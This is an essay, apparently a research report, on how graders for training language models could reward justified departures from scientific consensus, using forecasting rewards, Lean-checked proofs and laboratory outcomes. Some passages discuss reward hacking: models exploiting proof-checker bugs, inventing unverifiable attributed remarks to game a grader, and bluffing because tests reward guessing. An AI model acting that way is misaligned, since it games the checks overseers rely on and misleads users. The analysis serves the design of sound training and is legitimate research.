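The chemist Michael Polanyi had an unusual position in this argument, because leading scientists had wrongly rejected his work. During the First World War he developed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gases stick to solids. It assumed that a solid attracts gas molecules from a distance, strongly enough to hold several layers. When he presented it in Berlin, Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber objected that the known electrical forces could not act in this way. A rival theory by Irving Langmuir, in which the gas forms a single layer,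 became the standard one. Work in quantum mechanics identified a suitable force in 1930, and Polanyi's theory later proved correct for many materials.

Yet Polanyi (1963), in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, called the authority of current scientific opinion indispensable, while describing its dangers as "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". Scientists can't examine every odd claim in full, so they have to reject most of them as implausible. Polanyi gave the example of a letter in *Nature* with ample data showing that the length of pregnancy in various animals is a whole-number multiple of π. The data fit well, but nobody believed the claim, and they were right not to. Even a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability of a claim that starts at one in a million to only about 0.1%.

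Polanyi also doubted that scientists could avoid the problem by sounding less certain. He wrote that an opinion stated as a probability still goes beyond the evidence and is no easier to justify than one stated as a certainty. That is too pessimistic for a grader, which can check over many questions whether claims given a 20% chance come true about 20% of the time. But he was right that somebody still has to choose the number, and in 1916 Einstein and Haber would have chosen a low one.

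Polanyi's defence covered what journals print and universities teach, not what people may work on. *The Republic of Science*, an essay he published a year earlier, compares researchers to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle together. They work best if each watches what the others do and adds a piece when they see a chance. He thought that putting them under a single authority would make the group no more effective than the one person in charge.

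### Why a community gains from dissent

An unlikely belief can still be worth somebody's time. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point in 1990 by separating what each scientist should believe from how a community should divide its work. Suppose 100 scientists agree that a theory has a 90% chance of being right and its rival 10%. If all of them work on the favourite, they have a 99% chance of establishing it if it is true, so the community has about an 89% chance of success. Now suppose 95 would do just as well, and the other five would have a 50% chance of establishing the rival if it is true. Moving those five raises the community's chance of success to about 94%, even though each of them is probably working on a false theory.

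Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how communities lose this variety. In his computer model, scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments, using the one that currently looks better, and see the results of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of unlucky ones can lead the whole community to drop the better treatment. After that, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, or more stubborn scientists, somebody usually keeps testing the better treatment long enough to show that it is better.

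Zollman's real-world example was the bacteria that cause ulcers. In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, probably because his stain didn't show them. His study was well known, and for nearly 30 years it discouraged others from looking. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later ran simulations and found that limiting communication helps only in a fairly narrow set of conditions, mainly when the problem is hard and the better option is only slightly better. On easy questions, sharing everything is faster and does little harm.

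A language model that answers millions of people is close to Zollman's fully connected network, since everyone gets the same summary. Thais and colleagues warn that methods become less varied as similar models spread across fields. If every gastroenterologist in 1983 had consulted the same model, and it deferred to the consensus, each would have read that bacteria don't live in the stomach. But a model that wrongly rejected the consensus would also have misled all of them, whereas a mistaken professor misleads only a few classes, and other professors correct the mistake.

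The case for dissent therefore doesn't require a model to tell everyone that the consensus is wrong. Kitcher's five scientists need help with a theory they may not believe. In 1985, a model could have told a patient that doctors attributed ulcers to acid and, the same day, helped a researcher design a trial of antibiotics. A reward that judges only whether the final claims agree with the sources would not penalise the advice to the patient, but it might well penalise the help for the researcher if the answer said that the trial was likely to succeed.

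### What developers say they want

Anthropic asks for independent judgement most directly. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should be as confident in a claim as the evidence warrants, even where that puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They say it should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and they count deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. They also worry that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

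These aims fit the idea of a justified departure well. But the constitution doesn't define how good the reason for departing must be, which is the hard part, given the base rates. Anthropic uses the document in training and acknowledges that its models may not always live up to it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT, stays closer to the sources. For factual questions, it calls for evidence from reliable sources, emphasizing "positions with the strongest scientific support". On topics with several perspectives, the model should give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but from 1988 to 1994 the bacterial theory of ulcers had more evidence than acceptance, and the rule doesn't specify which should take priority. The wording quoted here dates from October 2025, and an August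 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI has gone furthest in telling its model, Grok, to distrust authority. It has done so partly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that one version told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025, GitHub user simonw (2025) posted a later version. It tells Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". For controversial questions, it tells Grok to run a search that represents "all parties/stakeholders". The Decoder (2025) reported that after Grok began looking up Musk's opinions before answering, xAI added an instruction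 that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

Requiring claims to be well substantiated is sound, and Marshall would not have objected to it. Requiring all parties to be represented is a worse rule for science, because it includes a party for having a position, whatever its evidence. A search on AIDS in 1990 that followed this rule would have given Duesberg a prominent place.

Such instructions can change a model's answers without giving it better evidence. In a New York Times test described by The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July 2025, mostly on government and the economy. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the earlier Grok 3 presented NASA findings alongside long-standing arguments for playing down global warming. An engineer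 at a French non-profit found misleading climate claims in about 10% of Grok's output. Grok's stated explanation was an effort to make it politically neutral, but a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence.

Distrusting the mainstream media is also different from resisting a false source. Miller (2026) reports in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Musk and X promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot. Yet in Kumar and Chopra's experiment, Grok-4.20 gave way to a wrong answer from a "verified source" more often than any other model tested.

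### How models rated a fringe theory

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) compared all four companies' models on the same fringe claim. The researchers wrote a statement based on the work of Frank Salter, who treats ethnic groups as extended families and counts immigration as a genetic loss to them. The statement begins with accepted ideas about evolution among relatives and stretches them to conclusions that mainstream biologists reject. The researchers asked the models to rate its scientific credibility from 0 to 100 according to the current consensus. They used two other statements as controls, one about basic evolution and one about a long-refuted theory of inheritance.

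Every model gave the control statements appropriate scores, averaging at least 95 for the accepted one and at most 5 for the refuted one. Ratings of Salter's theory varied widely between models. The table shows some of the average ratings from November 2025, when Scarso and colleagues ran the models through the API.

| Model | Average rating of the fringe claim |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 |
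| Grok 4 Fast | 70.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.9 |
| Grok 3 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25.0 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 |

The high scores came only from Grok's Fast versions, which ran the default chatbot on X. Letting those versions reason before answering lowered the rating by about 15 to 25 points and made it much less consistent.

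The same model could also give opposite verdicts depending on whether a user reached it through the website or the API. In February 2026 Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but on the website it rated the claim 0 in 13 of 15 runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. A few months earlier, Grok 4's ratings on the website had ranged from 10 to 92, then settled at 70 to 75 within two weeks, though no new version was announced. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 runs on the website and rated it 25 every time through the API.

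Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response, because any number places the claim on the same scale as real science. But a rating of 15 better conveys the useful fact that biologists reject the theory. Scarso and colleagues make a stronger point about instability. The evidence for a claim doesn't depend on which website a reader uses, so a grader whose ratings vary this much can't have a likelihood ratio near 99.

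The study can't show which model best separates frontier claims from fringe ones, because the only contrarian claim it tested for disagreement was a bad one. Its question was also about the present consensus, so a model that always deferred to the consensus would have answered perfectly. If asked the same question in 1984, that model would have given the bacterial theory of ulcers a low rating, correctly reporting the consensus at the time.

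In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), researchers made a language model present papers from viXra, an online archive that accepts almost anything, as mainstream science. They expected viXra's contributors to object that some of those papers might eventually prove right. Perhaps a few will, but calling them mainstream science is still false today, because that is a claim about the current consensus. The researchers also point out that a developer who can remove bad material from a model's answers can use the same ability to insert it.

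### How scientists and models judged new hypotheses

A novel claim is harder to judge than Salter's theory because no source has discussed it yet. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the puzzle behind each of a set of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the preprint authors' own. Then 5,259 of these authors gave usable ratings of the proposals' novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue each one.

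The scientists preferred ideas they thought were probably true. An increase in an idea's probability rating raised their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as an equal increase in its novelty rating. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the models' ideas, even ideas they rated just as highly.

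Bao and colleagues call this risk aversion. It is partly sensible, since money spent testing an improbable idea is usually wasted. But if every scientist avoids such ideas, nobody does the work of Kitcher's five dissenters.

Language models were poor substitutes for the scientists. Bao's team gave three models the same instructions and rating scale. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. The best model was a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches for sources, so looking things up helped somewhat. The models rated almost everything a little above average, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the models to use the whole scale made little difference.

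The models also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than human-written ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the machine-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the human-written ones 4.36. A grader with this bias would pass too many weak claims and favour the kind of text that the model in training already writes.

Training on experts' ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would prefer. It beat the leading AI judges by up to 27% and agreed with the experts more often than human reviewers agree with each other. But nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true, so the model learned scientists' preferences, which are another form of consensus. If its training data had come from gastroenterologists in 1983, it would probably have learned to give low ratings to the hypothesis that bacteria cause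 ulcers.

The models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which Bao's team defined as predictions that an expected effect is absent. Many medical reversals take this form, including the finding that compression stockings don't prevent blood clots after a stroke. Null hypotheses appeared in only 0.8% of the scientists' papers, and every model proposed them much less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed one, none of the models did.

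## Where can outcomes replace sources as the test?

A grader can score a forecast without checking whether any source agrees with it, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Similar tests are possible in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and in experimental science, where a measurement can contradict a prediction. In each case, a true contrarian claim can earn a reward before the consensus changes.

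### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The usual score for a forecast is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

loss = (p − y)²

A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. To use the score as a training reward, developers put a minus sign in front of it.

Suppose the true chance of the event is t. The average loss is then

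t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

The last term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The other term is zero only when p equals t, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the distance between p and y, a forecaster who believed the chance was 40% would have an average loss of 0.48 for saying 40% and 0.40 for saying 0%.

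On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 0.7. Suppose a contract trades at 70 cents but the event's true probability is 0.4.

| Forecast | Loss if it happens (40%) | Loss if it doesn't (60%) | Average loss | Loss if the market price is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
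| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0 |

A reward for matching the market favours 0.7, and a reward based on outcomes favours 0.4.

Rewarding outcomes can still teach a model to defer to the market. If the market price is usually more accurate than the model's own forecast, copying the price lowers the model's loss, so training will push the model to copy it. Departing from the price helps only where the model's own evidence improves on it.

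### Training a model on what happened next

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train an open model with 14 billion parameters. They took 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and picked a date for each while betting was still open. The model read news headlines from before that date and gave a probability. A later run added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

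They tested the results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

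Training made the models more accurate, but the market price was still much more accurate than any of them. Anyone who wanted accurate answers to these questions would have done better to use the price alone.

The trained model's disagreements with the market seem to have contained some information. Turtel and colleagues simulated betting one share on the side the model favoured in every question, and the bets made $52 in total. If the prices had been right and the bets independent, luck alone would typically have moved the total by about $14. This is decent evidence that some of the disagreements were justified, though many of the questions may have concerned related events and a real trader might not have got the last quoted price.

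The study also found that a training algorithm can spoil a proper scoring rule. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If an event with a 10% chance doesn't happen, a forecast of 0 scores 0.01 better than a forecast of 0.1. If it does happen, the forecast of 0.1 scores 0.19 better. The forecast of 0.1 therefore scores better on average, because 10% of 0.19 is more than 90% of 0.01. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so training favors the forecast of 0, which does better nine times out of ten.

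The training results matched this arithmetic. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme, although some answers now switched between English and Chinese.

### What *Future-as-Label* added

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, January 2026), from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, extends this work to a larger model. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. A program wrote the questions from news articles published up to a cutoff date, and the model saw nothing published later. The model made four forecasts per question, and the algorithm compared each forecast's reward with the average of the four, without dividing by the standard deviation.

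The reward was the log score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it penalizes overconfidence more severely. A forecast of 0.001 for an event that happens scores −6.9, whereas a Brier loss cannot exceed 1.

The training questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025. Both test sets came from February 2025 or later. One contained another 500 generated questions, and the other contained 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

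| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat an untrained one with seven times as many parameters.

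However, the starting Brier score of 0.247 is barely better than the score from saying 50% every time, and the paper doesn't compare its results with human forecasts or market prices.

Much of the gain may also come from the model stating its confidence more accurately, without getting better at telling which events will happen. If a group of forecasts is too high or too low by g on average, shifting them all by g lowers the Brier score by g². With an average gap of 0.218, an ideal correction of the untrained model's forecasts would have lowered the score by at least 0.047, compared with 0.068 from training. Such a correction needs hindsight, so this is a generous estimate of what simple rescaling could do. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing this kind of training with an external program that only adjusts the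 final probabilities.

The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine from later news reports whether each event had happened, and they discarded questions it couldn't settle with high confidence. So the reward still depends on sources. But these sources were published after the event and only had to report whether something visible had occurred, such as a court ruling, and newspapers are much more reliable on that than on what causes ulcers.

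### Market prices or outcomes?

A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. In the example with a price of 0.7 and a true chance of 0.4, the market's forecast scores better than the honest forecast 40% of the time. It takes about 43 similar questions before the honest forecast's average lead is twice as large as its typical random variation. If the market is off by 0.05, it takes about 1,500 questions.

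Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe the same difficulty using US presidential elections, which happen once every four years. They suggest training on market prices where similar events are rare, and on outcomes where they are common. It would be hard for a model trained only on prices to beat the market.

Combining outcomes and sources in one test can bring back deference to the source. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method that counted a forecast as correct if it lay within 15 percentage points of the market price, on the side of the actual outcome. With a price of 0.7, that means 0.70 to 0.85 if the event happens and 0.55 to 0.70 if it doesn't. The method therefore counts an honest forecast of 0.4 as wrong whether or not the event happens, and always counts a copy of the market price as correct.

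Xu and colleagues write that the choice "trade[s] variance for bias". Outcomes are authoritative but noisy, and they give little information about which step in a model's search or reasoning helped. Prices change often enough to provide regular feedback, but they can reflect thin trading or traders who copy each other. A price is still a much better target than a page of search results on the same question, because anyone who spots an error in the price can make money by correcting it.

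### A proof that contradicted expert opinion

Mathematics has a less noisy test. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices, takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Volker Strassen reached 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

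The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is 9/4. OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and another on 24 November that it is at least 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is ten times n².

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls being sceptical but having no strong argument for a higher value. A search-graded reward would have favoured "probably 2" as a best guess. That was a reasonable answer at the time, because a model with no proof had no good reason to say 9/4.

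Once a claim is proved, it doesn't matter how many experts disagree. A reward for checked proofs could never have gone to "2", because no valid proof of it exists.

People have also re-proved the October half in other ways. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs an explicit algorithm, which OpenAI's argument had not done. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the result to every field, meaning every number system in which the usual rules of arithmetic, including division, hold. They also showed that this line of argument could not get below 9/4, and the November proof showed that no method can.

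### What Lean checks

Much of the recent AI-generated mathematics comes with code for Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved.

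The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Its Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No valid proof of that version could exist, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass and establish something trivial.

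Sometimes the code proves less than the paper. Xena counts about 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume that it proved the main theorem.

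The formal version of the 9/4 result also differs slightly from the paper. Maier points out that the formal version's definition of an algorithm leaves out division. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields can avoid division without increasing it, but a reader has to know the subject to see that.

Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Xena reports that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Mathematics therefore still needs expert judgement, but much less of it. People have to agree on what the theorem says, and then a program can check the proof.

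### Confirming the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude models. The 1859 hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. The location of these zeros determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without an accompanying paper.

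Every reference work written before that day listed the Riemann hypothesis as an open problem, so a search-based grader would have marked "the Riemann hypothesis has been proved" as contradicted.

Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, so it is reasonable to doubt a new one. An author's reputation is not strong enough evidence to outweigh that record, but a formal check of the right statement is, because a false proof can pass only if it happens to exploit a bug in the checking software.

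Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit remaining flaws. Aaronson still bet that the proof would stand, noting that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

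The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) they explain how they checked four things:

- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and got the same exported proof.
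- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The proof.** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes creating one of the two after AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

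Someone could also fake a proof by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by listing everything the main theorems assume, which was only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Developers who use Lean for a training reward need the same precautions, because training rewards a model for exploiting any loophole it finds. They can set the theorem statement before the model starts, forbid new axioms and run more than one proof checker.

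The reward would still depend only on whether the theorem is true. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge put the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages, and that mathematicians are struggling to learn anything from the code. Developers who want proofs that people can follow will have to reward that separately.

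### Rewards from the laboratory

Researchers can turn some disputed claims in experimental science into predictions, even though the field has nothing like Lean's kernel. In 1954, for example, a grader could have asked how many chromosomes would be visible in the next clearly spread human cell, then scored the answer against the count instead of the textbook.

Some systems already learn from measurements. A protein language model writes chains of amino acids instead of sentences. In 2025 Nathaniel Blalock, Philip Romero and colleagues trained such models with a reward from a program fitted to laboratory measurements of how well earlier proteins had worked. They used the program because making and testing every design during training would have been far too slow. For one fluorescent protein, the trained model designed variants that glowed more brightly than any previously reported. The final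 test was still whether the new proteins glowed, which didn't depend on agreement with any textbook.

Periodic Labs, a company founded the same year, plans to extend the idea to physics and chemistry by building robotic laboratories and using their results as the reward for training AI scientists.

A laboratory can also make systematic grading errors. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the lab had made no new materials. In their view, the automatic analysis had misread many of the patterns, and most of the claimed discoveries were known compounds with their atoms arranged less neatly. A model rewarded by that analysis would have learned to make materials that the analysis misread.

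Unpublished results offer an easier test, because the experiment is already done and no search can find the answer. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, so it wasn't simply remembering them. The study only tested the model, but developers could use the same design for training if researchers held back their results until the model had answered. The study also provides little evidence about contrarian claims, because a model can predict most survey experiments well by knowing how people usually react. Experiments whose results experts predicted wrongly would be informative.

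### Where outcomes run out

Measuring real outcomes is slow and expensive. A search-based grader can score an answer in seconds, whereas the trial of compression stockings needed about 2,500 patients. Even checking a proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

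Developers can avoid the wait by training on events that have already happened, but the outcome may be in the model's earlier training data, or a search may return a page written after the event. Lee and colleagues report that both problems inflated early claims about how well language models could forecast.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a developer in June collects every resolved question of the form "Will this happen by December?" Most of these resolved early because the event had already happened, so "yes" is nearly always right. The 2025 Polymarket study avoided this in its test set by using only questions originally due to close before the researchers collected the data. It also showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass the model would already have learned the outcome. This limits the supply of resolved events for training.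 Lee and colleagues add that a model trained on a short recent period, such as an economic boom, might learn habits that suit only that period.

Waiting for new events avoids most of these leaks, but sources can still cause problems. Xu and colleagues note that models have retrieved fabricated web pages as evidence, as documented in one live forecasting benchmark.

Coverage is harder to fix. The questions in *Future-as-Label* were about politics, economics, companies and similar news, and they resolved within days or weeks. Many scientific disputes don't produce an event that quickly. A question about what an authority will say can have a clear outcome, but it rewards a model for predicting the authority. The answer to "Will WHO call the coronavirus airborne by the end of 2020?" was no, and a model that said so would have been rewarded even though the virus was already spreading through the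 air. Predicting the future consensus is better than repeating the present one if science corrects itself in time, but the reward is still for agreement.

Some questions never resolve clearly. Lee and colleagues give the example of whether ChatGPT has improved English education, and suggest using a model's own later estimate as the training target. The later estimate can draw on more evidence, but it is a judgement, not an outcome, so any error in it affects the reward.

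The remaining hope is that a model trained where outcomes exist will become better at weighing evidence where they don't. *Future-as-Label* offers a little support for this, since its model improved on human-written questions after training on program-written ones. But both sets contained only short-range forecasting questions about public events. Xu and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only on outcomes may in some cases learn little more than how often such events happen. Knowing that frequency would help on Metaculus, but not in deciding whether the defendants in the Haymarket trial were guilty, which no future event will reveal.

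## How could a grader allow a justified departure from its sources?

A grader can use only documents and arguments to judge a question like whether the Haymarket defendants were guilty, but developers could change how it uses them. The table lists five designs and how close anyone has come to training a model with each.

| Design | Closest version tried in training | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
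| An "unsettled" verdict that leaves the reward unchanged | No penalty for claims that the documents don't mention | Covering disputed claims too |
| Separate scores for reporting the sources and for the model's own probability | Marking how reliable each reasoning step is, judged by search results | Scoring both parts of one answer |
| Credit for dissent that survives a critic | Debate about mathematics problems | Debate about claims that sources contradict |
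| Weighing sources instead of counting them | Checking facts across several sources | Weights for independence, data, date and retraction |
| Peer prediction, which scores answers against other models' answers | Restoring truthfulness in a model trained to deceive | Questions on which the models share a mistake |

### An "unsettled" verdict

The grader OpenAI used to test GPT-5 could mark a claim "unsure". A training reward could ignore claims that get a similar verdict. In the first term of Chen's reward, F/(T + 1), the total T would then count only supported and contradicted claims. Adding the true leukaemia claim to nine supported ones would leave the score at 9/10 instead of lowering it to 9/11.

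A grader can treat a whole answer the same way by leaving it out of the group that the training algorithm compares. In the chromosome example, the model answers the question eight times and says "46" twice. If the grader removes those two answers as unsettled, the other six all say "48" and get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question and keeps answering "46" about a quarter of the time. This doesn't make the model more accurate, but if a developer later switches to the textbooks of 1960, there will still be "46" answers to reward.

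*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from the Chinese company Baidu, uses three verdicts, but only while preparing the reward. The researchers sample eight answers to each question from the original model. A verifier compares each claim with ten Wikipedia documents and labels it "support", "refute" or "not enough info". The researchers put supported claims on a checklist of facts that the trained model should mention, and use both supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model to recognise truthful statements. They leave "not enough info" claims out of both. During reinforcement learning, the reward model gives every claim a score between 0 and 1 and has no "not enough info" option, even for the kind of claim left out of its training data.

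A model can exploit a neutral verdict by making claims that nobody can check. Suppose an answer has nine supported claims, and the model could add a tenth with a 60% chance of support and a 40% chance of contradiction. Under the revised formula, adding it lowers the expected score from 0.900 to 0.873. Inventing a remark and attributing it to an obscure person leaves the score at 0.900, so training would favour the invention. Developers could have experts check a random 2% of unsettled claims and multiply the penalty for a false one by 50. On average, this would penalise the model as much as checking every claim, but it works only for claims that experts can check.

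The verdict "unsettled" also needs a definition. If it means that the sources are silent or divided, it covers the leukaemia claim and the origin of COVID-19, but not a claim in 1954 that humans have 46 chromosomes, because the textbooks then agreed on 48.

### Separate scores for the sources and the model's own view

An answer such as "Textbooks give 48, but I think 46 is 70% likely" contains two statements that a grader can check separately. It can compare the first with the textbooks. It needs an outcome, such as a later count, to score the second, and without one it has to leave that statement unscored. Using the Brier score to compare the second statement with the textbooks would reward the model for lowering its 70% towards zero. Developers would train the model's probabilities on questions whose answers become known and hope that the training carries over to the rest.

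*Only Say What You Know* has some of this structure, but it uses sources as the standard for both parts. It trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then build its final answer from the reliable steps. The training labels come from VeriScore, so a step counts as reliable if a search supports enough of its claims. For Llama-3.1-8B, a score combining the share and number of supported claims rose from 61.5 to 71.8. When the researchers changed some marks from unreliable to reliable, the answers became longer, which is good evidence that the marks affect what the model includes. If the model had been trained with the search results of 1954, it would have learned to mark "human cells have 46 chromosomes" as unreliable. It could still have considered 46 in its reasoning but would have left it out of the answer.

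Most tests don't ask for a probability at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing facts partly because tests penalise admitting uncertainty, so that guessing improves the score. They want developers to change how the main benchmarks score answers, instead of adding more tests for hallucination. One suitable rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

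p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to say that it doesn't know. Under ordinary marking, even a 5% guess beats saying nothing.

This rule discourages bluffing, but it still rewards a model for deferring to its sources. If the answer key comes from a search, p is the chance that an answer agrees with those sources. In 1954, "48" would have passed almost any threshold as the number of human chromosomes, because the sources agreed on that incorrect count.

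Split scores can also fail, because a model might learn to recognise the questions that somebody will eventually score, give careful probabilities on those, and say whatever pleases the reader on the rest. Developers can hide which answerable questions they will score, but a model may still recognise questions that nobody will ever settle.

### Dissent that survives a critic

A grader could credit a departure from its sources only if the answer states the consensus, gives specific evidence against it, describes what would prove the answer wrong, and holds up against an opposing critic's objections. Tjio and Levan's 1956 paper on the human chromosome number would have done well by this standard.

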